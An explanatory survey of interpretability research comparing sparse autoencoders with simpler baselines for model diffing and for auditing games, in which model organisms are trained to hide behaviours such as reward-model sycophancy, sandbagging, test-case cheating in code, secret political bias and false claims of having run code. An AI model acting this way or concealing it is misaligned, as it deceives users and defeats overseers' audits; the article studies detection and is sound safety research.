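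### Using one SAE to read any collection of text

HypotheSAEs needs an outcome to predict, but sometimes a researcher has only the texts. In *Interpretable Embeddings with Sparse Autoencoders*, Jiang, Sun and colleagues (2026) analysed such texts with an existing SAE. They ran each text through Llama 3.3 70B and recorded the highest value that each of the SAE's 65,536 latents reached anywhere in the text. The result works as a long checklist of concepts, most of them absent from any one text.

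They tested these checklists on four tasks: describing how datasets differ, finding concepts that occur together, grouping texts, and searching for texts with a given property.

#### Differences between datasets

Jiang and colleagues compared two datasets by counting how many texts in each dataset activated each latent and taking the 200 latents whose counts differed most. A language model relabelled these latents and condensed them into at most ten hypotheses.

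They built two baselines from language models. Both began by having a model compare the responses to each prompt and list the differences. One baseline then summarised these lists in batches and combined the summaries. The other sorted the differences into ten clusters and labelled each cluster from the five differences closest to its centre.

The SAE revealed some surprising patterns. Grok-4 clarified ambiguities in its prompts 20 percentage points more often than nine other leading models. LLaVA-Next, a model fine-tuned to handle images, sometimes added stray sentences beginning with "nobody" or "everybody", a pattern few people would have thought to look for.

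Jiang and colleagues scored each hypothesis by how much more often a language-model judge detected the behaviour in one dataset than in the other. The SAE's hypotheses had larger average differences than those from either baseline. The baselines also used 2 to 8 times as many tokens. The difference in token use was especially large when comparing many models, because the SAE processes each response once and can reuse the result.

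In these larger comparisons, the baselines may have missed differences because they were instructed to look for properties that appeared in the target model's response and in none of the others. Suppose Grok-4 asks a clarifying question, and each of the other nine models independently has a 10% chance of asking one too. The chance that none of them does is 0.9⁹, or about 39%, so the baseline would have to ignore the behaviour in the other 61% of cases. The SAE method only needed the behaviour to be more frequent in Grok-4 than in any other model.

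#### Concepts that occur together

Jiang and colleagues also looked for unexpected correlations, which can reveal biases or faults in training data. They measured how strongly two latents go together with normalised pointwise mutual information,

NPMI = ln[p(i, j) / (p(i) × p(j))] / −ln p(i, j),

where p(i) is the share of texts that activate latent i and p(i, j) is the share that activate both. The measure is 0 when the latents are unrelated and 1 when they always appear together. If 10 of 1,000 texts are in Croatian, 20 contain many emojis, and all the Croatian ones are among those 20, the score is ln(0.01 / 0.0002) / −ln 0.01, or about 0.85. Rare pairs can therefore score highly. The researchers ignored pairs whose labels had similar meanings, such as "dog" and "pet".

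In each of three tests, 10 texts were planted among 990 ordinary ones. In one test the planted texts were in Croatian with many emojis, in another they explained baseball rules in slang, and in the third they gave conservative economic opinions in an academic tone. The SAE method recovered the planted correlations in all three tests. The baseline was a language model that received all 1,000 texts at once and was told to list up to ten correlations, including small ones. Across ten shuffles, whether the model found the planted correlations depended on the order of the texts.

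This is the SAE's clearest win over a language model, but the baseline was weak. Finding a correlation in 1% of a large collection mostly requires counting, and the language model had to do it in a single reading.

The same method found a fault in the data used to train Tulu-3, an open language model. Features for mathematics and lists in the prompts often appeared with "hope" in the responses, because many answers to maths problems included the phrase "I hope it is correct". Jiang and colleagues then confirmed that Tulu-3 had learned to use the phrase, even on some coding problems, while a comparable Llama model never did.

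The language-model baseline also missed this correlation. But the SAE led the researchers to a fixed phrase, which a program that counts repeated phrases could probably have found with very little compute. Less literal patterns, such as the planted economic opinions, would be a harder test for such a program.

#### Grouping and searching

Jiang and colleagues wanted to group solutions to school maths problems by reasoning style, so they kept only the 500 latents whose labels were closest to "step by step reasoning". This produced one group of solutions that used words like "first" and "then", another that used "so" and "since", and a third that went straight through the calculations. Ordinary embeddings tend to group texts by subject, and they grouped these solutions by topics such as money or time, as did embeddings given an instruction to focus on reasoning.

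To check the groups, a language model tried to assign each solution to the right group using only the groups' descriptions. Averaged over the three groups, it was right about 68% of the time for the SAE's groups and 78% for those from ordinary embeddings. The SAE's groups were new and relevant to the question, but less distinct. The comparison didn't include a language model that first describes the reasoning style of each solution, which would be a more direct baseline.

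The search task used 30 to 50 queries on each of six datasets of 10,000 texts. SAEs matched or beat the other methods, and did best on text resembling the chat data Goodfire trained them on. When the query was "model stuck in repetitive loop", an ordinary embedding found a text about loops, while the SAE found one that repeated itself in French. Combining the SAE with the strongest baseline worked better than either alone.

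This result doesn't fit the division between known and unknown concepts, because the user names the concept in the query. But unlike in ordinary detection, there are no labelled examples for training a probe. SAEs may therefore be useful for known concepts when someone needs to search for many of them and has no time to collect examples of each.

### A better baseline for comparing models

Kempf, Schrodi and colleagues (2026) soon put the result on differences between datasets to a stronger test. In *Simple LLM Baselines Are Competitive for Model Diffing*, they improved the language-model baseline and compared it with the SAE method on model diffing. Neel Nanda co-authored both papers.

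Their baseline also starts by having a language model list the differences between each pair of responses. It then replaces the models' names with a placeholder, so that "Model A is more verbose" and "Model B is more verbose" end up in the same cluster. The clustering algorithm sets the number of clusters, and a language model turns each one into a hypothesis. The program then counts how many of the cluster's differences were attributed to each model, and discards the cluster if fewer than 65% were attributed to the same one. So a cluster of 100 differences is kept if Model A is the more verbose one in 70 of them, but not if it is in only 55.

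Kempf and colleagues improved the SAE method too. They let the reader see the prompt as well as the response, since "Yes, you should do it" means different things after different questions. They also raised the number of hypotheses from 10 to 40.

#### Two numbers instead of one

They argued that the earlier way of scoring hypotheses combined two different qualities, so they measured these separately. For each pair of responses, a judge decides whether a hypothesis applies, and if so, which response fits it better. Frequency is the share of pairs to which it applies. Accuracy is the share of those pairs in which the judge picks the model that the hypothesis predicted. The earlier score corresponds roughly to the share of pairs where the hypothesis is right minus the share where it is wrong, which equals

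frequency × (2 × accuracy − 1).

A hypothesis that applies to 10% of pairs and is always right about them scores 0.10 × (2 × 1 − 1) = 0.10. A hypothesis that applies to every pair but is right only 55% of the time gets the same score, 1 × (2 × 0.55 − 1) = 0.10. In a test with 500 pairs, the first is right about all 50 pairs it applies to, while the second is right about 275 and wrong about 225.

The first could be an important but uncommon behaviour, while the second might be noise. Random guessing would get at least 275 out of 500 right only about 1.4% of the time, but if a method produced 40 worthless hypotheses, one of them could easily do this well by luck.

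Kempf and colleagues also had three language models rate each hypothesis from 1 to 5 for how interesting and how abstract it was. A hypothesis about punctuation is at the bottom of the abstraction scale, and one about how a model handles uncertainty is near the top. They recorded the acceptance rate as well, which is the share of hypotheses that the judge confirmed on the same data used to generate them.

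#### The three experiments

In each experiment, both methods studied responses to 1,000 real user prompts, and the researchers tested the hypotheses on 500 others.

The first experiment compared Qwen 2.5 7B with a version fine-tuned to give risky financial advice, training that also makes a model behave badly more generally. Both methods found the harmful advice. The baseline's hypothesis, that the fine-tuned model "provides advice that is unethical, dangerous, or harmful", applied to only 3.4% of pairs but was right for all of them. The SAE's closest hypothesis, which also covered advice that was counter-intuitive or presented with too much confidence, applied to 17.2% of pairs and was right for 96.5% of them.

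On the older score, the SAE's hypothesis gets 0.16 and the baseline's gets 0.034. But the SAE's hypothesis scores higher mainly because it is broader, and someone worried about dangerous advice might well prefer the baseline's narrower one.

Only the baseline reported that the fine-tuned model's responses were much shorter, averaging 68.1 tokens instead of 495.8. The SAE method may have missed this because it records a latent as present if it is active on even one token, so long responses activate more latents by chance. If an irrelevant latent has a 0.2% chance of being active on each token, it will appear in about 13% of 68-token responses and 63% of 496-token ones. Many irrelevant latents could then look like real differences and obscure the difference in length. The SAE method doesn't always miss length, since it did report shorter answers in the second experiment. A simple token count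 would have shown the difference in both experiments.

The second experiment used a version of Gemma 2 9B fine-tuned to assume, without saying so, that its user was a woman. Neither method detected this assumption. Both instead found side effects of the training, such as shorter and more repetitive answers.

Kempf and colleagues investigated why. The model did assume the user was female when asked what to wear to a wedding, but only 57 of the 1,000 prompts seemed likely to elicit this assumption. They generated 200 more responses to each of those 57 prompts from both models. Fewer than 7% of these responses assumed a female user, and the fine-tuned model did so no more often than the original. The judge was also unreliable, since it treated "especially for women" as an assumption about the user in one response and as general advice in another.

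The behaviour was therefore almost absent from the text, and no method that used only this text could have found it. The SAE had no advantage here because it was applied to Llama's activations on the responses, not to Gemma's own activations, which made it a black-box tool for studying Gemma. Better prompts or access to Gemma's internals might have exposed the assumption.

In the third experiment, the researchers compared two versions of Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite without knowing in advance how they differed. Both methods found that the newer version used more tables, and a direct count confirmed a rise from 0.7% to 13.9% of responses. The SAE method also explicitly identified an increase in mathematical notation, which the baseline only hinted at. Equations rose from 5.2% to 11.1%.

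#### A tie with different strengths

Overall, the two methods' hypotheses were similarly accurate, frequent and interesting. The baseline usually had a higher acceptance rate. But on the Gemini models, the SAE's hypotheses were right 72.3% of the time, compared with 63.4% for the baseline's. This was the only experiment that used an ordinary product update instead of a deliberately altered model, so the SAE's lead is worth testing again on more pairs of real models.

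The methods differed most consistently in abstraction. The baseline's hypotheses had average abstraction scores of 3.8 to 4.3 out of 5, and the SAE's had 2.4 to 3.5. On the Gemini tables, for example, the baseline described organised information, while the SAE method described the characters that draw a table's lines. A third method, which looked for individual tokens where two models differed most, also found mainly formatting, so lower abstraction may be common to methods that start from individual tokens.

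Specific descriptions are easier to verify with a simple count than abstract ones, but harder to understand. They can also be strange. One SAE hypothesis was that the risky Qwen model used more connecting words, such as "as" and "or", in sentences that encouraged harmful actions. The raters gave it 4.33 out of 5 for interest, perhaps because it mentioned harmful actions, and that possibility is a reason not to rely much on those ratings.

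Kempf and colleagues compared the quality of the results but didn't compare how much compute each method uses. Their baseline has a language model read every pair of responses, so the SAE probably still takes less compute when someone wants to compare many models. For a single comparison, the baseline is easier to set up and its results are easier to read.

### Counting and reading

Peng and colleagues' division between known and unknown concepts doesn't predict the results very reliably. SAEs do well in searching by property, where the concept is known, but only tie in model diffing, where it is unknown. It may matter more whether the task depends on counting weak patterns across many texts or on understanding a few texts well. SAEs are good at counting because they apply the same list of concepts to every text. Language models are better at understanding a text, but they can miss a rare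 pattern when given a thousand texts at once.

The improved baseline did well because a language model read each pair and a program grouped and counted the results. The baseline for planted correlations could divide the work in the same way. A language model could list perhaps 20 properties of each of the 1,000 texts, and a program could merge properties with similar meanings and calculate the same NPMI scores that Jiang and colleagues used for latents. If this recovered the Croatian texts with emojis no matter how the texts were shuffled, the SAE would still cost less but would no longer be more reliable.

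## Finding hidden behaviour, compared with questioning the model

Comparing models by their outputs works only if the behaviour appears in the outputs. Kempf and colleagues' altered Gemma model was trained to assume that its users were women, but it did so too rarely on ordinary prompts for either method to detect. Someone auditing a single model faces the same difficulty, and the model may also deny the behaviour when asked. Reading the model's internals seems promising here, because a model that acts on a fact must represent it somewhere. The simple alternative is to keep questioning the model.

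### How an auditing game works

Nobody knows the right answer in a real audit, so researchers build test cases with a known answer. In an auditing game, one group trains a model, called a model organism, to have a hidden behaviour. Investigators who don't know the behaviour then study the model with a given set of tools and try to identify it. The researchers judge each tool by its uplift, which is how much it improves the investigators' results over questioning the model alone. Uplift can be negative because a misleading tool takes time away from asking questions.

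The best-known game comes from *Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives* (Marks, Treutlein and colleagues, March 2025). The hidden objective was to get high scores from the reward model, an automatic grader used in training, even where its preferences were mistaken. *AuditBench* (Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues, 2026) reports that three of the four teams detected this. SAEs were one of several techniques in the game, and *The Model Organism Lottery* (Szablewski, Konar-Steenberg and colleagues, 2026) attributes the teams' success to inspecting which latents were active. Nanda later told Marks that the game had partly inspired an interest in using interpretability for debugging.

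The game also produced a strong baseline, semantic search over the training data. The search represents the meaning of each document and of a query as vectors, then returns the documents closest to the query. An investigator who suspects that a model is trying to please its grader can search for that idea and read the results. This works well when a model learned its objective from documents describing it, because the answer is written in the data. If a behaviour emerged from rewards instead, there might be no such document.

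Semantic search also requires the training data. The model's developer has that data, so SAEs have to compete with search when the developer runs the audit. Outside auditors usually can't use either method, because they generally have only black-box access to models before release (Cywiński, Ryd and colleagues, 2025, *Eliciting Secret Knowledge from Language Models*). The main exception is a model whose developer has published the weights but not the data, which lets auditors use an SAE but not search.

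The March 2025 result came from four teams, which is too few to tell how many teams would have succeeded without SAEs. Researchers have since replaced the human teams with AI agents so they can repeat a game many times.

### AuditBench

Sheshadri and colleagues used such agents on 56 models, all made from Llama 3.3 70B. Each model plays a fictional assistant with one of 14 behaviours, such as always flattering the user, giving only positive feedback to people from Anthropic, or subtly favouring Russia's interests in policy discussions.

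The team made four models with each behaviour by combining two ways of teaching it with two ways of discouraging disclosure. Some models learned from 3,000 example conversations mixed with 3,000 ordinary ones, and others from 40,000 synthetic documents describing the behaviour. The models often still admitted to the behaviour when asked, so the team used supervised fine-tuning (SFT) to train half of them on responses with the admissions removed. It trained the other half with KTO, which also uses the original admissions as examples to avoid, and this reduced admissions more than SFT did.

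The investigator was an agent running on Claude Haiku 4.5, a small Anthropic model. It could always chat with the target, and in 12 of the 13 configurations it also had one extra tool. After writing 25,000 tokens, it made ten guesses, and a language model counted the run as a success if any guess was right. Each configuration had 16 runs on each target, for 896 runs per configuration and 11,648 in total.

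The black-box tools change how the agent prompts the target or samples its responses. In the three most successful ones, a helper model writes a varied batch of inputs and returns all the results at once. The white-box tools were:

- **SAEs**, with an automatic label for each latent.
- **The logit lens**, which turns an activation from the middle of the model into the tokens it would predict from there.
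- **Activation oracles**, which are language models trained to answer questions about activations.
- **Steering** in two forms, one towards honesty and one towards the activations that appear when a model is pushed to disclose.

| What the agent had besides ordinary chat | Successful runs |
|---|---|
| Three black-box tools with a helper model | 51.6%, 53.2% and 58.0% |
| Nothing | 35.5% |
| The same three black-box tools without the helper | 34.5% to 35.0% |
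| Summaries from an automated testing program | 30.9% |
| Steering towards honesty | 22.3% |

The best black-box tool had an uplift of 22.5 percentage points, while honesty steering had an uplift of −13.2 points. SAEs and the logit lens helped little on any type of model. Activation oracles and the other form of steering were the best white-box tools, and each beat plain chat on 8 of the 14 behaviours.

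Nearly all of the black-box advantage came from the helper model, since the same tools without it did no better than chat. So SAEs did about as well as simple questioning and clearly worse than well-organised questioning.

#### The best case for SAEs

One model expressed scepticism about AI regulation, but only when discussing specific legislation. The agent found this in 1 of 16 runs by chatting and in 8 of 16 with an SAE. The SAE showed latents about AI governance, regulation and criticism of government, which led the agent to ask about AI policy until the bias appeared. This is how supporters expect an SAE to help, but even here activation oracles succeeded in 14 of 16 runs and two of the black-box tools in 15.

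The jump from 1 to 8 also probably overstates what an SAE would do for a new model, for two reasons. If the SAE had made no difference, a gap at least this large in its favour would still arise in roughly one comparison in 130, and there were 56 models to compare. The team had also used this model, along with 11 others, to tune its tools, including the filter that decides which SAE latents the agent sees. The case is still useful evidence, because the latents plainly relate to the behaviour.

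The SAE tool had two limitations. It gave the agent a fixed report on the latents active for 50 standard prompts, and the agent couldn't run it on other conversations, whereas the helper model could write new inputs based on a hint from the agent. This matters because a behaviour that appears only in discussions of legislation may barely affect the activations on general questions. The SAE was also trained on the original Llama and not retrained on the altered models. These limitations can't explain the whole result, because activation oracles used the same 50 prompts and did better. An SAE tool that the agent could run on any text would still be worth testing.

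### Why useful evidence often failed to help

Before the full experiment, Sheshadri and colleagues checked whether each tool's output contained evidence of the hidden behaviour. Some tools that did well on this check did not improve the agent's performance. The team calls this the tool-to-agent gap and gives three explanations for it.

The simplest explanation is that agents underuse their tools. In two thirds of the runs that offered a black-box tool without a helper model, the agent never called it. When agents did use these tools, they often chose inputs that produced the same answers the model would have given anyway. The helper model fixes this by producing many varied inputs.

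Tools can also distract agents. Agents that read summaries from the automated testing program then questioned the target about a third as often as agents with chat alone. Half of them used those questions to test ideas from the summaries, such as whether the model wanted to preserve itself, which agents with chat alone almost never raised. Honesty steering caused a similar problem, because the steered models often falsely admitted to misbehaviour. The agents noticed that the steered and unsteered answers differed and followed the false lead.

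The third explanation matters most for SAEs. Checking whether a clue fits a known behaviour is much easier than working out an unknown behaviour from the clue. One model cheated on impossible programming problems by writing code that recognised the test cases. Its SAE report included a latent for the input and output formats of competitive programming problems. Someone who knows about the cheating can see the connection at once, but the agents asked general questions about puzzles and coding and missed it.

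Losses at each step compound. Suppose an SAE shows a real clue for 60% of models, the agent notices the clue in half of those cases, and it guesses correctly from half of the clues it notices. The SAE then leads to the right answer for 15% of models, and ordinary chat may already be enough for some of those. The same SAE output would look impressive in a demonstration, where the reader knows what to look for.

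A stronger investigator might lose less at each step, so SAEs could become more useful as agents improve. But it would also ask better questions, which would raise the baseline. The experiment used only one small model as the investigator, so it can't show which effect would be larger. Agents also misread black-box evidence. One model became more and more enthusiastic as a conversation went on, and agents mistook this for flattery even though the testing program's summaries described the pattern directly.

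### Results that favour reading the internals

White-box tools have done much better elsewhere. Minder, Dumas and colleagues (2025), in *Narrow Finetuning Leaves Clearly Readable Traces in Activation Differences*, compared altered models with the originals they came from. They ran both versions on 10,000 passages of unrelated text and calculated, for each of the first five tokens,

δⱼ = average over passages of (altered model's activation at token j − original model's activation at token j).

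The passages are unrelated to the hidden behaviour, but if fine-tuning has pushed every activation slightly in one direction, averaging preserves that push and cancels most of the variation between passages. The researchers then found the tokens closest to δⱼ and used δⱼ to steer the fine-tuned model. For one model that had acquired a preference for cats after training only on lists of numbers, the closest tokens included "cat", "tiger" and "kitty".

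They gave this evidence to a GPT-5 agent and tested it on 33 altered models. With the evidence and five chances to question the models, the agent identified at least the broad nature of the training for 91% of them. An agent that could ask 50 questions but didn't have the evidence did so for 39%. The agent with the evidence gave a detailed description, graded at least 4 out of 5, for 30% of the models, compared with 1% for the agent without it. When the agent with the evidence couldn't ask any questions, it still identified the broad nature of the training for 82%.

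This uplift is far larger than any white-box tool's average in AuditBench. However, it comes from subtracting activations, without an SAE, and the method also requires the original model. The baseline was plain questioning, without a helper model to write varied inputs or a program to compare the two models' outputs systematically. Comparing the method with an agent that had both would have been a better test.

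Cywiński and colleagues included stronger black-box methods. They trained models to keep one of three secrets: a particular word, an encoded instruction in the prompt, or the user's gender. A small auditor model read an exchange with one of these models and guessed the secret, with or without a tool's output.

For the SAE, they had to decide which latents the auditor should see. They scored each latent by

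(average activation on the chosen tokens) × ln(1/d),

where d is how often the latent is active on text in general. A latent that averages 2 and is active on 0.1% of tokens scores 2 × ln(1,000), or about 13.8. One that averages 5 but is active on half of all tokens scores only 5 × ln 2, or about 3.5. The score therefore favours latents that are unusual as well as strong.

SAEs and the logit lens both raised the auditor's success rate above the baseline in most settings. Running the tools on the original models, which had no secret, gave no benefit except for the encoded instruction, which the original model could partly decode. So the useful information came from the secret. Lists of tokens helped more than SAE labels, perhaps because the secrets were mostly single words or simple facts. Black-box methods still did best in every setting, and exceeded 90% for the encoded instruction and the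 user's gender.

A newer white-box tool may do better than SAEs. *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations* (Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues, 2026) introduced a method that describes activations in ordinary language. Anthropic's *Natural Language Autoencoders* describes a game with an altered Claude Haiku 3.5, whose hidden motivation made it put chocolate in every recipe and ask for tips. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues report that agents with the tool outperformed baselines and could succeed without the training data, so the tool can work where semantic search cannot. But this was one deliberately altered model, and *Would this change your answer?* found no uplift from SAEs, activation oracles or this newer tool on behaviours nobody had implanted.

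#### A game that questioning lost

In *Auditing Games for Sandbagging*, Taylor, Black and colleagues (2025) ran a game in which black-box methods failed. Investigators received five models and had to decide whether each was sandbagging, which means hiding an ability during a test. After up to 160 hours, they had classified one model correctly. Another 80 hours and permission to train the models raised the total to two. Linear probes for deception did somewhat better than questioning, but they also raised false alarms about innocent models.

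The team tried SAEs only after the game, when everyone knew the answers. On the sandbagging models, some of the most active latents had labels about programming errors, hedging and refusal, which might have been a useful clue. But on the original Llama, which was not sandbagging, the most active latent during the tests was about explaining a refusal, even though the tests contained no explicit refusals. A team that saw this during the game might have wrongly concluded that the original Llama was sandbagging. Taylor and colleagues remained largely divided on how much SAEs would have helped.

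AuditBench can't measure this kind of mistake, because all of its target models have a hidden behaviour and an agent that makes nine wrong guesses isn't penalised if its tenth is right. In a real audit, a tool that makes every model look suspicious could do considerable harm.

### How much depends on the training of the test models

The large uplift from activation differences has an awkward explanation, which is that the training data is narrow. Every example shares a subject, such as baking cakes, so a model can predict the data slightly better by always leaning towards that subject. Minder and colleagues tested this by replacing the part of each trained model's activation along δⱼ with the original model's value. The altered models did worse on their own training data, and two of the three did better on unrelated text, as one would expect if the constant lean towards the subject were a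 form of overfitting.

A behaviour that emerged during a model's ordinary training might leave no such trace. The researchers found little or no readable trace of ordinary chat training, which covers many subjects. Mixing unrelated text into the narrow data also weakened the traces. Adding one unrelated document for every ten about the behaviour made a significant difference, and with equal amounts, the agents' average grades no longer showed that they had identified even the subject.

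Cywiński and colleagues found the same problem in their own experiment. In an earlier draft, they trained the secret-word and user-gender models without adding unrelated conversations, which made white-box tools unrealistically effective on the secret-word model. For the revised version, they added ten times as much unrelated data, and all the methods became largely ineffective on direct questions about the secret word.

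#### The same quirk, trained in different ways

Szablewski and colleagues measured how much such choices matter. They made 61 models from two small base models, using seven training methods to train in three harmless quirks: false beliefs about baking, a preference for Italian food, and a habit of mentioning submarines in military discussions. They adjusted the training so that models with the same quirk showed it about equally often. Any remaining difference in how easily a tool found the quirk would then come mostly from how the model had learned it.

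The differences were often large, and the ranking of the training methods changed from one quirk to another. Adding the quirk during the model's regular preference training, which is closer to how a real problem might arise, often made it harder to find. Quirks were harder still to find in 96 further models, which the researchers trained on responses from models that already had a quirk or had instructions to show one. Activation oracles identified quirks copied from a trained model 16.3% of the time, compared with 41.1% in models trained directly. The copies may have avoided the telltale style of the original training data because they learned only from another model's normal responses.

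Mixing in unrelated data was an unreliable precaution. In eight comparisons with activation oracles, it made the quirk harder to find in two, easier in two and made little difference in four. SAEs gave so little valid signal that Szablewski and colleagues left them out of the main results. Their models were very small and the quirks harmless, so the exact figures may not hold for large models. But the results are a good reason not to rely on a tool that has succeeded on models trained in only one way.

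AuditBench varied its training methods too, and its white-box results depend on them:

| How the model learned the behaviour | Training against disclosure | White-box tools on average, compared with chat |
|---|---|---|
| Documents | SFT | 6.7 points higher |
| Example conversations | SFT | About the same |
| Documents | KTO | 3.5 points lower |
| Example conversations | KTO | 3.8 points lower |

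The first row includes honesty steering, which did 11 points worse than chat on those models. The other four white-box tools averaged about 51%, compared with 40% for chat. Most of that gain must come from activation oracles and the other form of steering, since SAEs and the logit lens helped little.

Black-box tools benefited from the same quirk of training. The best of them succeeded in 86.6% and 82.6% of runs on the two groups of models that had learned from documents, probably because its inputs resembled those documents. Its overall average was 58.0%, so it must have averaged only about 31% on models that had learned from conversations. On the hardest group, which combined conversations with KTO, no tool of any kind beat chat by more than 2.1 points. Sheshadri and colleagues say that nobody knows which group best resembles a future model with a real problem. If it is the hardest one,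 all the tools perform about equally poorly.

#### Damaged models

Training can also make a model artificially hard to investigate. *How to train your model organism* (Wang, Bau and Wallace, 2026) examined models that other researchers had trained to follow a hidden rule, such as when to recommend buying a car. These models had learned to answer only yes or no, so an investigator who asked one for its reasons got no explanation. This makes questioning less effective for a reason unrelated to secrecy.

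White-box tools also performed worse. When Wang and colleagues retrained 80 of these models with a gentler method, the logit lens improved most on the ones that regained the most general ability. They also found that, across 19 models from *The Model Organism Lottery*, the logit lens worked better on those that had kept more general knowledge, with a rank correlation of 0.76 (where 1 would be a perfect match). A correlation across 19 models is uncertain, but it suggests that crude training can hide a behaviour from a tool as well as expose it. Researchers therefore can't correct for unrealistic training just by lowering every white-box score.

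One remedy is to move each altered model part of the way back towards the original:

new weights = (1 − q) × original weights + q × altered weights.

Setting q = 1 leaves the altered model unchanged, and setting q = 0 removes the behaviour. The aim is to find a value in between that keeps the behaviour and restores most of the lost ability.

#### Behaviour that nobody implanted

The more direct remedy is to test tools on problems that arose by themselves. Kane, Jiao and colleagues (2026), in *Uncovering Hidden Behaviours in Language Models via Limited-Parameter Finetuning*, did this with a tool that trains the model instead of reading it. They train a small random share of the adjustable weights on blatant examples of a suspected behaviour. A model that already has the behaviour in some hidden form should pick it up more easily than one that doesn't. Their measure is

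score after training a share p of the weights / score after training all of them.

Qwen3.6-35B, an open model, sometimes writes that it has run code that it could not have run. With 5% of the weights, the ratio was 0.64 for this behaviour. It was 0.00 for lashing out at users and for recommending hard drugs, neither of which anyone had observed in the model.

The tool can only confirm a behaviour the auditor already suspects, because the auditor has to name it before collecting examples. It may also work only when the behaviour is fairly strong. Kane and colleagues also tested it on seven AuditBench models based on Qwen, and it separated all seven from the original, but they had picked models that already showed their behaviour clearly. They did not compare it with baselines in a realistic audit. In the Qwen case, other researchers had already used a black-box method, a large automated search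 for prompts that bring out unexpected behaviour, to find the false claims about running code.

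## Explaining a single behaviour, compared with reading the transcript

Sometimes an investigator already knows what a model did and wants to know why. For example, a user asked Gemma 3 27B, an open Google model, to explain a script with a function called randomNum(max, min). The function multiplies a random fraction by the first number, rounds down and adds the second, so randomNum(10, 2) returns whole numbers from 2 to 11. Gemma's explanation gave the range as 2 to 9.

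Gemma made this kind of mistake in 26 of 30 responses, but in 1 of 30 when researchers renamed the parameters to "a" and "b" and changed nothing else. The original names had apparently led it to treat "max" as the highest possible result.

A good explanation of a behaviour should help someone predict what will happen when the prompt changes. *Would this change your answer?* uses such predictions to test interpretability tools. An investigator reads a transcript and a proposed edit to the prompt, then estimates how likely the edit is to change the behaviour. If a tool helps explain the behaviour, an investigator who uses it should predict more accurately than one who has only the transcript.

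### How CHIVE makes its questions

Marks and three co-authors built an automated system called CHIVE (Counterfactual Hypothesis Investigation Via Edits). It collects 30 responses to each of several thousand prompts, mostly from real conversations with chatbots. Claude Opus 4.6 looks for unexpected behaviour in the responses. When it finds some, it tries 10 to 15 edits to the prompt. After each edit, the system collects 30 new responses and measures how often the behaviour occurs. An investigation costs about $1.90 in model fees.

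In the randomNum case, Gemma was still wrong 57% of the time when the parameters were called "upper" and "lower". Adding a comment that explained what each parameter did only reduced the error rate from 87% to 73%.

Claude also writes an explanation of each behaviour, but it may be partly wrong, so the researchers use only the measured results as the answer key. Each test question is a claim that a certain edit would change the behaviour's frequency by at least 30 percentage points. The claim counts as true if the edit changed the frequency by at least 50 points and false if it changed it by 15 or less. They leave out anything in between.

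Renaming the parameters reduced the error rate from 87% to 3%, so that claim is true. Showing Gemma the function without the rest of the script raised it from 87% to 93%, so a claim about that edit would be false. False claims are plausible because they come from edits that Claude thought worth trying.

For Gemma, this produced 4,433 claims. The researchers removed those with vague causes and balanced the true and false ones. They then dropped edits whose effects they couldn't reproduce or that changed several things at once, which left 1,294.

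### The three tools

The investigator, Claude Opus 4.8, always had the transcript. In some runs it could also call one of three tools up to five times. The SAE is the only repurposed method among the tools; the other two are newer.

With the SAE, Claude chose up to 32 tokens per call and received the labels of the 15 most active latents at each token. Five calls could therefore return up to 2,400 labels (5 × 32 × 15).

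Researchers train activation oracles on questions whose answers they know from the original text. For example, they ask what a conversation is about when the prompt told the assistant to discuss quantum mechanics. Claude chose part of the transcript and asked the oracle a question about the activations there.

A natural-language autoencoder (NLA) doesn't need questions with known answers. It consists of two language models. The first turns an activation h into a written description z, and the second turns the description back into an activation ĥ(z). Training minimises

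‖h − ĥ(z)‖².

An NLA is therefore like an SAE with a few paragraphs of text in place of the sparse code. This formula doesn't require the text to be true, or even readable. To keep it readable, Fraser-Taliente and colleagues first train both models on summaries written by Claude. In CHIVE, the investigator could request descriptions of up to 32 tokens per call.

These descriptions contain many errors. *Understanding Confabulation and Rethinking Reconstruction in Activation Explanations* (Lek, Xia and colleagues, 2026) examined several published NLAs, including the one CHIVE used for Gemma. Of the claims in that NLA's descriptions, 76% either had no support in the text Gemma was reading or contradicted it. Some of the unsupported claims could still be true of Gemma's internal state, since a model can represent things the text doesn't mention. But many details are plainly invented. In one example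 from another model, the text gave a performer's real name as Di'Jonn Grizzell, and the description gave three different names.

The descriptions still carry a lot of information. A language model given only the description of a Gemma activation could pick the text's true continuation from ten options 98% of the time.

### The result

The researchers scored the predictions by AUC, where random guessing gets 0.5. They repeated the Gemma test with two other companies' models as the investigator.

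| What the investigator had | Claude Opus 4.8 | GPT-5.5 | Gemini 3.1 Pro |
|---|---|---|---|
| Transcript only | 0.814 | 0.819 | 0.793 |
| Transcript and SAE | 0.812 | 0.809 | 0.746 |
| Transcript and activation oracle | 0.810 | 0.810 | 0.784 |
| Transcript and NLA | 0.808 | 0.812 | 0.654 |

None of the tools improved any investigator's score, and the SAE and NLA significantly lowered Gemini's. When the researchers varied how many calls Claude could make and how many tokens it could inspect per call, the uplift ranged from −0.012 to +0.004, and every result was compatible with no effect.

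Several other changes made no difference. The researchers tried a second target model, Qwen3-8B, with and without written reasoning, and restored all the claims they had filtered out. They also had another Claude model search overnight for better prompts and settings for each tool.

The transcript-only score left some room for improvement, though nobody knows how much, because some outcomes may be impossible to predict without running the experiment. Separately, the researchers trained a large Qwen model to predict how edits would change its own behaviour. On the unfiltered claims, it scored 0.033 higher than Claude did from the same transcripts. This gain probably didn't come from special access to its own internals. When two smaller models were trained on the same data, each predicted the other's behaviour as well as the other predicted its own.

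### Why the tools did not help

The investigator did use the tools' output. With the NLA, Claude changed its yes-or-no answer on 16% of the true claims and 10% of the false ones. More than four fifths of these changes were towards predicting that the edit would have no effect. Its accuracy fell from 73% to 63% on true claims and rose from 74% to 81% on false ones, so the gains and losses roughly cancelled out. Most of the changes with the SAE were also towards predicting no effect.

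Two examples suggest a reason. In one, Gemma had recommended MiniLM for building a chatbot, although MiniLM can't write text. The proposed edit added a reminder that the chatbot must answer in natural language. The NLA's descriptions showed no sign that Gemma distinguished models that write text from models that don't, so Claude correctly predicted that the reminder wouldn't help.

In the second example, a headline said that a television star "Gave The Crew More Than Expected", and Gemma wrote a story about secret charity. Replacing "Crew" with "Fans" stopped this. The NLA's description at "Crew" mentioned only a 1960s television programme, so Claude again concluded, this time wrongly, that the edit wouldn't matter. In both examples, the fact that the description didn't mention a cause was only weak evidence that the word had no effect.

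The researchers checked the NLA's output for 479 true claims and found an explicit statement that the edited detail caused the behaviour for only 3 of them (0.6%). Having the NLA describe every token in the transcript raised this to 1.2%. SAE output is even less suited to stating causes, because it lists the concepts active at each token without showing whether one led to another.

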